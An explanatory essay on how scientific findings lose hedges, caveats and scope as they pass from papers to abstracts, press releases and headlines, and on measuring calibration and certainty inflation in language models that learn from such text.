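# How Hedges Are Lost When Science Is Popularized, and What Language Models Learn from the Result

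## Hedges, strength of claims and calibration

Scientists usually qualify what they report. They write that a drug "may" lower blood pressure or that their data "suggest" a link, and near the end of the paper they list reasons why the result could be wrong. Other people then retell the finding in press releases, news stories, blogs and social media posts (together, its downstream text) and drop some of the qualifications. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text that include both papers and retellings. These models also often state things more firmly than they should. Learning from the retellings may be part of the reason, but this is hard to demonstrate.

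An invented finding shows how the qualifications go. Researchers ask 412 Danish office workers how they spend their evenings and how long they sleep. Those who walk after dinner turn out to sleep 19 minutes longer on average. The result might then appear in four places:

- Discussion section: "Among the 412 Danish office workers we surveyed, those who walked after dinner slept 19 minutes longer on average than those who did not. Evening walking may lengthen sleep. However, a single survey cannot show cause, and people who sleep well may simply have more energy for a walk."
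- Abstract: "Office workers who walked after dinner slept longer than those who did not. These results suggest that evening walking may lengthen sleep."
- Press release: "An evening walk can help people sleep longer, new research shows."
- Headline: "Evening walks give you a longer night's sleep"

The abstract keeps "may" and adds "suggest", but it drops the warning about cause and the word "Danish". The press release changes "suggest" to "shows", "may" to "can", and office workers to people. It also drops the comparison between walkers and non-walkers, leaving only the claim that walking does something. The headline drops "can" and extends the finding to the reader. Nobody collected new data between the first version and the last. Such a rise in certainty from rewording alone is certainty inflation. Each writer could probably defend their change, since abstracts have word limits and headlines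 have even less room.

### Four things a retelling can lose

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly". The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term in 1972 for "words whose job it is to make things more or less fuzzy" (Hyland, 2005, *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*). Boosters, such as "clearly" or "proves", strengthen commitment. Hedges and boosters are the main epistemic markers, the wording that signals how sure a writer is or what a claim is based on. They strongly affect a text's expressed certainty, which is how sure it sounds regardless of the evidence or the writer's private beliefs. In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland counted both in 240 research articles from eight disciplines and found that hedges were more common, at 14.5 per 1,000 words compared with 5.8 for boosters.

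The number of hedges lost in popularization is only a rough measure of how much doubt was lost, because academics hedge for several reasons. Hyland describes them hedging to be precise, since "X may cause Y" is sometimes exactly what they know, but also to protect their reputations in case the claim fails, and out of courtesy to colleagues who might disagree. A courteous "we suggest" may tell the reader little about the evidence, and it is often impossible to attribute a given hedge to one motive.

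Unlike a hedge, a caveat is a separate statement of a study's limits, such as the discussion section's remark that a single survey cannot show cause. An editor can therefore delete it without changing the claim. This happened with the invented abstract, where "may lengthen sleep" survived but the caveat about energetic good sleepers did not. Someone comparing only the two sentences that contain the claim would not notice the deletion.

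Writers can also lose a finding's scope, meaning whom or what it covers. They often do this by using a generic, a claim about a whole class with no stated quantity or limit. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which could refer to some, most or all statins and patients. Scientists write this way too. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review, describes two ways this happens. A team may study 100 American smokers and draw a conclusion about "smokers". Or it may recruit only American men and describe the sample itself as "smokers", so the reader never learns that the sample was limited.

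The last thing lost is the distinction between correlation and cause. The survey found a correlation, which is that the walkers slept longer. Saying that walking lengthens sleep is a causal claim, because it implies that a person who took up walking would sleep longer as a result. The survey doesn't establish this, since it would have come out the same way if good sleep made people walk. Many phrases fall between these two claims, and some, such as "can help", sound modest but still assert a cause. Researchers who compare papers with press releases grade such wording on a seven-step scale of causal strength.

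A writer can drop any of these and keep the others. "Evening walks may lengthen sleep" keeps the hedge but loses everything else. "The office workers who walked slept longer" needs no hedge, because it reports only what the researchers observed.

Peters and colleagues took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote each one as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge. They asked 432 people, as well as ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate them on five-point scales. Raters judged the past-tense and hedged versions to apply less broadly than the generics, by 0.36 and 0.30 of a point. Hedging lowered credibility by 0.14, while the past tense raised it by 0.05. These effects are small, but they suggest that a writer can use the past tense to narrow a claim without sounding doubtful about it. Laypeople also read the generics as broader and more credible than most scientists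 did, and the two models rated them higher still. When a scientist writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events," the public may therefore read a stronger claim than the scientist intended.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text but is a poor assistant.

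Suppose that in the training text "evening walking" is followed by "may improve sleep" three times in ten and by "improves sleep" the other seven. The training penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match those proportions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates this standard result for neural networks in general. Whether evening walking improves sleep does not directly affect the penalty, which is computed from the text alone. But the model's prediction depends on everything earlier in the passage, so it can learn that "may" is more likely in a discussion section than under a headline. A model that has read a great deal of confident journalism may therefore still be able to write like a cautious scientist.

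Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists the usual steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that score well, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program can check. These steps affect tone as well as content, so if the people or programs judging the answers favour those that sound sure, the model will tend to sound sure, whatever text it was pretrained on.

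### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims made with that confidence are true. Guo and colleagues put it simply: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more, is the expected calibration error (ECE):

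$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. For each bin, acc is the share of predictions that are correct and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, each with 90% confidence, and 70 are true. All the claims fall into one bin, so its weight is 100/100 and the error is 1 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, which means the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it makes another 100 claims at 60% confidence and 60 are true, the new bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the error over all 200 claims drops to ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

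The model could have reduced its calibration error to zero by attaching 70% to each of the original 100 claims, but its confidence would not show which 30 were false. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term "discrimination" for the missing ability to tell true claims from false ones. (The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, would improve only from 0.25 to 0.21.) Similarly, a chatbot that put "may" in every sentence might hedge in line with its average error rate, but its hedges would be useless for judging any particular answer.

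Calibration is called linguistic when the confidence is expressed in words. It is harder to calculate because there is no agreed percentage for a word like "may". One solution is to group answers by how strongly they are worded. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) did this with answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Of the answers that expressed complete or near-complete certainty, 15% were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording. The Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whether their wording was strong or weak, so their wording was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

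Computing a model's calibration error requires knowing which claims are true. Exam questions come with an answer key, but there is often no way yet to tell whether a new scientific finding is true. Researchers can still check whether a model's retelling sounds as sure as the paper did.

### Internal probability, wording and fidelity to a source

The question "how confident is the model?" can have three meanings. It can refer to the model's internal probability for an answer, which researchers can estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. It can refer to the certainty that the model's words express, which is all that most users see. When the model is rewriting someone else's text, it can also refer to fidelity, meaning whether the new version is as certain in its wording as the original. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration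 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating internal probabilities and worded confidence as interchangeable, since a model can have one well calibrated and the other poorly calibrated.

Imagine asking a model ten times whether evening walks lengthen sleep. It answers yes six times and no four times, so its internal probability for yes is about 0.6. Say that on all questions where it splits like this, its more frequent answer is right 60% of the time. Internally it is then perfectly calibrated. But each yes arrives as a flat "Evening walks lengthen sleep", and the user cannot see the split. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for scoring the mismatch in a response of *L* sentences:

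$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(s_l) - \mathrm{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

For a one-sentence reply, the score is 1 − |dec − conf|, where dec is how decisive the sentence sounds to people and conf is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. If the flat yes has a dec of 0.95 and a conf of 0.60, it scores 1 − |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.65, whether or not it is true. Suppose the same model is then asked to summarize the discussion section and writes, "Evening walking may lengthen sleep among Danish office workers, though the survey cannot show cause." The summary is very faithful to the source, even though the model's own answers badly overstate its confidence.

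Real models show similar splits. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that virtually all the models tested answered decisively even when they were internally unsure, and that the hedges they produced on request did not track that uncertainty well. The split may be even starker in base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports good internal calibration for nearly all the base models tested, as long as they answered without reasoning first. (A preference-tuned version of one of them, Mistral-7B, was much less well calibrated.) Yet Yona and colleagues, in a paper arguing for a research agenda, write that base models rarely express doubt unprompted. The paper also describes these models in passing as "trained on authoritative internet text", which hints at a cause but does not test it.

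A paraphrase can misrepresent its source even when what it says is true. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology report that gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed. The model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the report and presented the disease as the explanation. Even if the patient had the disease, the paraphrase would still be a stronger claim than the radiologist made. Their measure of certainty distortion therefore compares a rewrite with its source, without checking whether the claim is true.

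Summarizing faithfully also doesn't help when the source overstates. A model that faithfully summarizes the press release about evening walks will repeat "new research shows" and omit the qualifications already missing from it.

Downstream text could make a model sound surer than the science warrants, by teaching it the phrasing of press releases and headlines. It could also actually make the model surer, if reading the same flat statement many times raises the internal probability of a claim that the original papers left open. The difference matters because a model that has only picked up a confident style could presumably learn another, while a model with inflated probabilities has lost the uncertainty it would need to express. A chatbot may also overstate a finding for reasons unrelated to the news. Its raters may have preferred confident answers, or it may have dropped the "may" because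 someone asked it to be brief.

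## Hedging inside the research paper

Hyland counted hedges in 26 articles on cell and molecular biology and found one every two or three sentences. His earlier paper, *Writing without conviction?* (1996), and later work attribute hedging to the three motives already mentioned: precision, self-protection and courtesy.

Hedges of precision carry information about the evidence. Hyland quotes a biology article in which the researchers write that "inflation of hyphae during bending may cause a redistribution" of the narrower hyphae, the threads that make up a fungus. The word "may" shows that the biologists inferred the causal link, and without it they would be reporting an inference as a fact.

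Scientists often protect themselves by writing as if a judgement were not their own. In one of Hyland's examples, electronic engineers write that "the data suggest that the saturation point of our core material limits" a magnetic field. This wording lets them blame the data if the claim turns out to be wrong. A biologist told Hyland in an interview that "we'd prefer to say the relationship lies in the data than our heads."

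As an example of a hedge used for courtesy, Hyland quotes a marketing article: "We suggest that antecedent variables can be conceptualized as comprising three distinct levels." A way of sorting variables is more or less useful, not true or false, so the authors have little uncertainty to report. By writing "we suggest", they offer their scheme to colleagues as one possible view. Cutting those words would make them sound bossier, but it wouldn't misstate any evidence the way cutting "may" from the sentence about the fungus would.

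Authors also sometimes leave out hedges when they feel doubt. A sociologist told Hyland, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". Hedging varies by field too. Hyland found 20 hedges per 1,000 words in marketing articles and 8.2 in electrical engineering, and attributes such gaps partly to how much writers and readers already agree on. Engineers who share methods and assumptions with their readers have less need to hedge.

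Sometimes a hedge disappears for a good reason. Hyland found that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. Textbook authors mostly present claims that their field has since accepted, so they have less need to hedge. But a paper's discussion and abstract are written by the same authors about the same data, so no such change justifies dropping a hedge from the abstract.

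### From the discussion to the abstract

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared how strongly authors state their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The articles came from eight journals published by MDPI, on subjects from agronomy to the humanities. Thelwall used GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI language model, to identify each article's main result from the full text and rate how strongly the author claimed it in each section, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Thelwall dropped articles that lacked any of the three ratings, often because they had no separate discussion or conclusions. About 14,000 articles remained, with journal totals ranging from 193 for *Humanities* to 2,955 for *Healthcare*.

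In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The highest was sometimes the conclusions and sometimes the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. Most of these differences were too large to put down to chance. The ratings were much closer together in the humanities and social science journals. Those two journals also had the weakest claims overall, so perhaps their papers are cautiously worded throughout.

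The study used one publisher's papers and one model's ratings, with no human ratings. Thelwall argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how language models will interpret an abstract. That seems fair, but other models may rate the same sections differently, and the result can't show that people would notice the difference between sections. The set-up may also be flawed, because the model rated all three sections together, with each one labelled. It was presumably trained on many papers in which authors voice their doubts in the discussion, so the labels may partly explain its ratings. Giving it the passages separately and without labels would test this.

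Mur-Dueñas (2021), cited by Thelwall, counted hedges in business management articles and found them more common in the discussion than in the conclusion. This supports only part of the pattern, since the comparison leaves out the abstract.

Exaggeration may not explain all of the difference between sections. An abstract mostly reports what the researchers observed, while a discussion mostly interprets it, and observations need fewer hedges.

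### Are papers themselves becoming less cautious?

The full text of papers also contains fewer hedges than it once did, at least in some journals. In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) used a program to search 2,652 research articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021 for about 50 hedging terms, such as "could" and "appear to". The rate of these terms fell by about 40%, from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words. (These figures appear in a *Science* news report excerpted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*.) Yao and colleagues connect the fall with a more promotional style of science writing.

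That reading may be right, but the count can't establish it. The search terms included "approximately", which often just marks a rounded number. A program also can't easily tell that "could" is a hedge in "the treatment could help" but not in "the patients could not walk".

In *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, Yang and Guo (2025) dealt with the second problem by reading every match in context. They studied 240 articles from four fields, published in 1960, 1990 and 2020. They counted boosters as well as hedges, and the rates below are per 10,000 words.

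| Field | Hedges, 1960 | Hedges, 2020 | Boosters, 1960 | Boosters, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 143.8 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 43.9 |
| History | 132.6 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 92.9 |
| Physics | 117.9 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 84.0 |

Hedges fell by 36% to 40% in every field. In education and history, boosters fell almost as steeply, so the balance between the two hardly changed. Authors in those fields seem to have become plainer rather than more confident. In engineering and physics, boosters barely declined. Physicists went from using more hedges than boosters in 1960 to using more boosters than hedges in 2020, which looks more like a real shift towards confidence. Most of the drop in hedging in physics came before 1990.

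Other studies have found mixed trends. Yang and Guo's review includes a study by Hyland and Jiang of articles from 1965 to 2015, which found that hedges became rarer in applied linguistics and sociology but more common in biology and electrical engineering. Another study in the review covered biochemistry from 1972 to 2017 and found that hedges declined while boosters increased. These studies use different word lists and journal samples, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is real. I would not generalize the decline in *Science* to all research writing.

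Since late 2022, many scientists have drafted or polished their papers with chatbots, which may be changing how they hedge. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from four machine-learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT. Ten common hedges, such as "may" and "suggest", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level at about 9.3. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would also have increased assertive words, so the pattern fits chatbots removing hedges. This argument is weak, because decades before chatbots, hedges in physics and engineering fell while boosters (words that express certainty) barely changed.

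The pattern also varies by field. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied 638,937 abstracts of preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They fitted a trend line to the months before ChatGPT's release and tested whether the slope changed afterwards. The trend in hedging turned downwards in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but upwards in medicine. Words expressing certainty also picked up in the medical abstracts, so these did not simply become more cautious. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute any of these changes to chatbots, because editing habits and translation tools changed over the same years.

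### Spin in reports of clinical trials

Clinical trials allow a stricter test of abstracts, because researchers normally name a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. If the difference in that outcome between treated patients and the others is statistically nonsignificant, chance could plausibly explain it, and the trial has not shown that the treatment works. Readers can then check whether the abstract reports this.

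*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined 72 such trials for spin, defined as reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights a benefit despite the nonsignificant result or distracts readers from that result. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and, in the main text, in 31 discussion sections (43%) and 36 conclusions (50%). The discussion was again the most careful of the three, this time as judged by human readers.

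All 72 trials had disappointing results, which researchers have a motive to spin, so spin is probably less common in trials as a whole. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 trials that had been the subject of press releases, whatever their results, and found spin in 28 of the abstract conclusions (40%). Fourteen of these did not acknowledge a nonsignificant primary outcome. Others compared patients with their own earlier condition instead of with the control group, or extended the result to people or uses that the trial hadn't covered. Identifying spin is partly a matter of judgement, and the two reviewers' agreement averaged 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

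Spin and lost hedges are separate problems. Suppose a drug fails to reduce pain overall, but patients under 50 happen to do a little better. If the abstract says "The drug may reduce pain in younger patients", the claim is hedged but hides the overall failure, and a reader who judged the abstract by its hedges would call it cautious.

Spin affects readers. PLOS Blogs' *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle* describes an experiment in which Boutron and colleagues gave cancer clinicians trial abstracts either with spin or with the spin removed. Those who read the spun versions were more likely to think the treatment beneficial, and more interested in reading the full paper, which might have corrected that impression. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* (2017) casts doubt on that correction, because an exaggerated abstract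 may influence how people interpret the rest of the article.

Spin in the abstract may also shape what the public hears. Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 93% of press releases when the abstract's conclusions contained it, and in only 17% when they did not. The link held after they allowed for journal type and trial size. Whether a press officer had written the release made no difference.

### Checking a claim against the paper's own evidence

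Papers outside clinical trials seldom have a primary outcome to check the abstract against. Thelwall's ratings show which section sounds surer, but not which one the evidence supports. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a paper's claims exceed its evidence. They call a claim overstated when its wording goes beyond what the paper's methods and results justify, even if the claim is true.

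James and colleagues started with 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Each paper's reviewers had all given it the same overall score. Eight language models picked out the authors' own claims from the abstracts and introductions, 10,641 in all. The models then searched the rest of each paper for sentences, tables and figures that supported each claim, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Next, they scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with the peer reviews as context. The researchers used these scores to train smaller models to do the scoring.

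RIGOURATE tested whether wording alone could change a score by rewriting a claim from one paper several ways while keeping the evidence fixed. The paper studied how embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences, move during training. A version with the words "formally prove", applied to the claim that embeddings converge at a single point, scored 0.85 because the paper contained experiments but no such proof. A version beginning "our observations suggest", which called the movement one of several processes at work, scored 0.1. This is a single example, from a paper that one of RIGOURATE's authors co-wrote. The rewrites also changed more than the hedging, since "one of several" is a smaller claim as well as a more tentative one.

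Across the whole collection, claims with higher scores contained more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely", and slightly fewer such as "show" and "demonstrate". Suggestive wording appeared in fewer than 5% of claims, so there were few hedges to lose. Machine-learning authors apparently overstate more by adding absolutes than by leaving out "may", so counting missing hedges would not detect most of this overstatement.

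To check the scores, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is respectable, but 30 claims is a small sample of more than 10,000. The best trained model reached a concordance of 0.58 with the panel's average scores, up from 0.32 before training (1 is again perfect). Its error averaged 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish a claim at 0.85 from one at 0.1, but not one at 0.2 from one at 0.1. Because the target scores came from language models, the concordance mainly measures how well one model can imitate a panel of others. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

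### The abstract as a baseline

Researchers who ask whether news sounds surer than science often compare news stories with abstracts, which are short and easy to collect. But an abstract can sound surer than the paper's own discussion section, so the result depends on which part of the paper they use. Suppose that, on Thelwall's ten-point scale, a discussion section rates 5, its abstract 7 and a news story about it 6. The journalist has been more cautious than the abstract but has overstated the finding relative to the discussion. The journalist may have phoned the scientists and put back a caveat that they had left out of their abstract.

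Comparing a story with the paper's discussion section instead doesn't fully solve the problem. Some of the section's hedges are courtesies that a journalist can drop without misleading anyone, and Boutron and colleagues found spin in 43% of the discussions they examined. Comparing the story with the results would be better, but that requires expert readers or a tool like RIGOURATE, which is still fairly rough.

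The choice of baseline also affects measurements of certainty inflation in language models. Many full papers are behind paywalls while their abstracts are free, so a model may have been trained only on the abstract's firmer version of a finding. If the model repeats that version word for word, comparing its output with the abstract will show no inflation.

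## How popular writing rewords a scientific claim

Someone retelling a finding for the public can make it sound surer by changing only a word or two. Imagine a trial in which 38 amateur runners drink either cherry juice or a lookalike after a long run, and the juice drinkers report less muscle soreness. These invented sentences show five ways of rewording the result:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
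| Deleting a modal verb | Cherry juice may reduce soreness. | Cherry juice reduces soreness. |
| Replacing "suggests" with "shows" | The trial suggests that cherry juice reduces soreness. | The trial shows that cherry juice reduces soreness. |
| Removing the researchers | Sports scientists in Leeds argue that cherry juice reduces soreness. | Cherry juice reduces soreness. |
| Turning a sample result into a generic | The runners who drank cherry juice felt less sore. | Runners who drink cherry juice feel less sore. |
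| Moving a caveat | In a trial with only 38 runners, cherry juice reduced soreness. | Cherry juice reduced runners' soreness. (Nine paragraphs later: The trial had only 38 runners.) |

Deleting "may" removes the doubt from a claim without changing the rest. Replacing "suggests" with "shows" goes further, because it replaces the hedge with a booster. Peters and colleagues describe experiments by DeJesus and colleagues (2019) in which undergraduates often judged claims introduced by "shows" or "demonstrates" to be at least as conclusive as the same claims with no introduction. A journalist who writes "research shows" may therefore sound surer than one who just states the claim.

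When a rewording leaves out the researchers, their claim reads like common knowledge instead of a view that other scientists may not share. The generic sentence in the fourth row differs from the original by little more than a missing "the" and a change of tense, but it covers every runner instead of a few dozen.

A writer may keep a caveat but move it later in the article, where only people who read that far will see it. Varttala (2001), in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, cites a study of how newspapers adapt medical papers. The newspapers put the main conclusions at the top of the story and a condensed account of the methods at the end, where editors may trim it further.

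### Latour and Woolgar's five types of statement

In 1979 the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types by how certain they sound. Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, proposed using their scale to describe what happens in popularization. Stomach ulcers, which doctors used to blame on stress and acid, make a convenient example (the sentences are again invented):

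- Type 1 is open speculation: "It is tempting to speculate that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers."
- Type 2 has strong qualifiers, such as "may" or "suggests": "These biopsies suggest that a bacterium may cause stomach ulcers."
- Type 3 has a light qualifier: "Two doctors recently reported that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers."
- Type 4 is the plain statement of a textbook: "The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers."
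- Type 5 is so familiar that specialists state it only when an outsider asks. A doctor who finds the bacterium simply prescribes antibiotics.

Even a numbered reference puts a claim in type 3, because a citation that appears to support the claim also implies that it still needs support.

The ulcer claim moved up this scale over many years as evidence accumulated, but a writer who overstates certainty can quickly move a claim from type 2 to type 4 without new evidence.

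Fahnestock warns that the scale may give a false impression of rigour, since how certain a statement sounds also depends on who is reading. When Watson and Crick ended their 1953 paper on DNA with a coy remark about a "possible copying mechanism", their colleagues almost certainly took it as a stronger claim than the wording suggested. The scale also does not account for scope. "The runners who drank cherry juice felt less sore" and "Runners who drink cherry juice feel less sore" get the same rating because neither has a qualifier, although the first describes only the runners studied and the second describes runners in general.

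### Fahnestock's matched articles

Fahnestock mostly compared papers in *Science* with short pieces about the same research in a popular magazine from the same publisher. (The magazine changed its name every year, from *Science79* to *Science85*.) One of the papers, by the biologist David Roubik, described a newly discovered tropical bee that eats dead animals.

| Roubik's paper | *Science82* |
|---|---|
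| The bees "appear to hydrolyze" the flesh (break it down chemically) with a secretion from their glands. | "The bees chew flesh after coating it with an enzyme that breaks it down." |
| Tagged bees came and went all day, "suggesting that animal food is passed by trophallaxis" (mouth to mouth) to nest mates. | The bees fly back to the nest, "where the substance is regurgitated to fellow worker bees". |

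Roubik saw the tagged bees travelling to and from a carcass and inferred that they were feeding the others. The magazine's version reads as if he had watched them do it. Fahnestock classes this as a move from type 2 to type 4 on the five-type scale.

Other changes added certainty without removing a hedge, so a count of deleted hedges would miss them. Roubik wrote that the species had lost the body parts that bees use to transport pollen. The magazine called it "the only species that cannot carry pollen", which he had not claimed. Another paper reported that cheetahs are genetically very alike, and listed the elephant seal, the moose and other mammals with similarly low variation. The magazine's writer left these mammals out and compared cheetahs with specially bred laboratory mice.

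The rewording matters more when the subject is people. In 1980 the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley reported that far more boys than girls did extremely well on a mathematics test. They wrote "We favor the hypothesis that" the difference comes from superior male ability, and added that their data were "consistent with numerous alternative hypotheses". *Newsweek* dropped "We favor the hypothesis that" and printed the rest of the clause as "The authors' conclusion". Naming the researchers made them appear to vouch for a firmer claim than the one they wrote, instead of making the claim more tentative. Fahnestock adds that Benbow and Stanley seem to have answered their critics if an article gives them the last word.

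Fahnestock's evidence shows that hedges can disappear, but not how often they do. She calls the study preliminary, chose the matched passages herself, and prints them for only five subjects. One of the five is a counterexample. The magazine's item on a possible cancer gene hedged its claims, saying that researchers "believe they have found" a gene that "may have caused" a patient's tumour, and that people "may inherit" such genes.

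### Popular articles that hedge more than papers

Varttala counted hedges in 60 articles totaling nearly 300,000 words. For each of three fields, he took ten research papers and ten features from *Scientific American*, a popular magazine. The rates below are per 1,000 words, and the totals include kinds of hedge not listed separately.

| Field and source | Modal verbs, such as "may" | Full verbs, such as "suggest" | Miscellaneous, including loose numbers | All hedges |
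|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, papers | 5.18 | 7.46 | 2.43 | 30.65 |
| Economics, magazine | 4.37 | 4.06 | 7.32 | 28.06 |
| Medicine, papers | 3.42 | 4.99 | 5.32 | 22.05 |
| Medicine, magazine | 6.65 | 4.70 | 12.06 | 38.46 |
| Technology, papers | 1.95 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 21.85 |
| Technology, magazine | 4.08 | 3.06 | 11.74 | 30.90 |

The magazine features had 74% more hedges than the papers in medicine and 41% more in technology, but 8% fewer in economics. Some of the extra hedges have little to do with doubt, because magazine writers often give a round number where a scientist would give the exact one. Without the hedges counted as miscellaneous, the features had 58% more than the papers in medicine, 9% more in technology and 27% fewer in economics. But rounding can't explain why modal verbs were about twice as common in the medicine and technology features as in the papers.

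These results contradict Fahnestock's less directly than they seem to. Specialists wrote the *Scientific American* features, which were more than 3,000 words long, whereas journalists probably wrote the short pieces in Fahnestock's magazine. Varttala's counts are therefore better evidence of how scientists write for the public than of how reporters do. He also couldn't match features with papers on the same findings, because the features covered much broader topics.

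A rate of hedging also doesn't show which claims are hedged. A feature might state its main finding flatly and then use "may" a dozen times about future treatments that the original paper never mentioned. Fahnestock noticed something similar, and thinks popular science consists mostly of firm facts and open speculation, with little in between. Her example is a magazine piece on hibernating bears, which suggested speculatively that the research could someday help people with kidney disease. She suspects that the writer prompted the scientists to suggest a practical use. An article like this can have more hedges than the paper even if its central claim has lost its only hedge. Researchers would have to compare individual claims to detect that loss, as some later large-scale studies of news try to do.

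Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, compared abstracts and US newspaper articles about genetically modified crops. Two of them labelled random sentences as certain or uncertain without being told the source. Here too, they marked more of the popular sentences as uncertain, 28% compared with 20% of those from abstracts. This is weak evidence, because the percentages come from only 78 and 75 sentences and the difference was not statistically significant. The labelling rules also counted vague attributions, such as "some people claim", which are natural in reports of a public controversy. The comparison also used abstracts, which are less cautious than discussion sections.

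Choi and colleagues had hoped to settle the matter with software trained to detect hedges, but it was too unreliable on these texts. They also cite Varttala (1999), which found that hedging is typical of both popular and professional medical articles. The safest conclusion is that popular science does contain hedges, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular finding keeps its hedge.

### Why writers drop hedges

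The simplest reason popular writers drop hedges is that a short magazine item has no room for every qualification an expert would want. The writer also risks less by omitting them. Fahnestock reads Roubik's hedges partly as self-protection, which a magazine writer doesn't need when readers know nothing about bees.

Hedges are also lost because they weaken a finding's news value. According to Fahnestock, popular science appeals to readers by presenting a discovery as wonderful or useful. Neither appeal works well for a finding that may not be real. She also argues that even if a writer translated the paper faithfully, general readers would add some certainty themselves, because they have little interest in whether an effect has been established and move on to what causes it, whether it is good news and what to do about it. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence from readers.

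Writers may also believe that doubt puts readers off. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, note that journalists sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear of making the public more sceptical and the science less credible. They reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in total, all of which compared a message that expressed uncertainty with one that did not. The effect depended on the kind of uncertainty:

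- Disagreement among experts or studies accounted for most of the harm to belief and credibility. It never had a positive main effect.
- Numbers, such as a range or a 65% chance, usually made the message more persuasive or made no difference.
- Admitting a gap in knowledge ("more research is still needed") had mixed effects.
- Reminders that any scientific finding may change also had mixed effects, but few experiments tested them.

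In a set of experiments on chemical hazards, ranges raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. Gustafson and Rice include these experiments in their table, so their statement that numbers never had a negative effect is slightly too strong.

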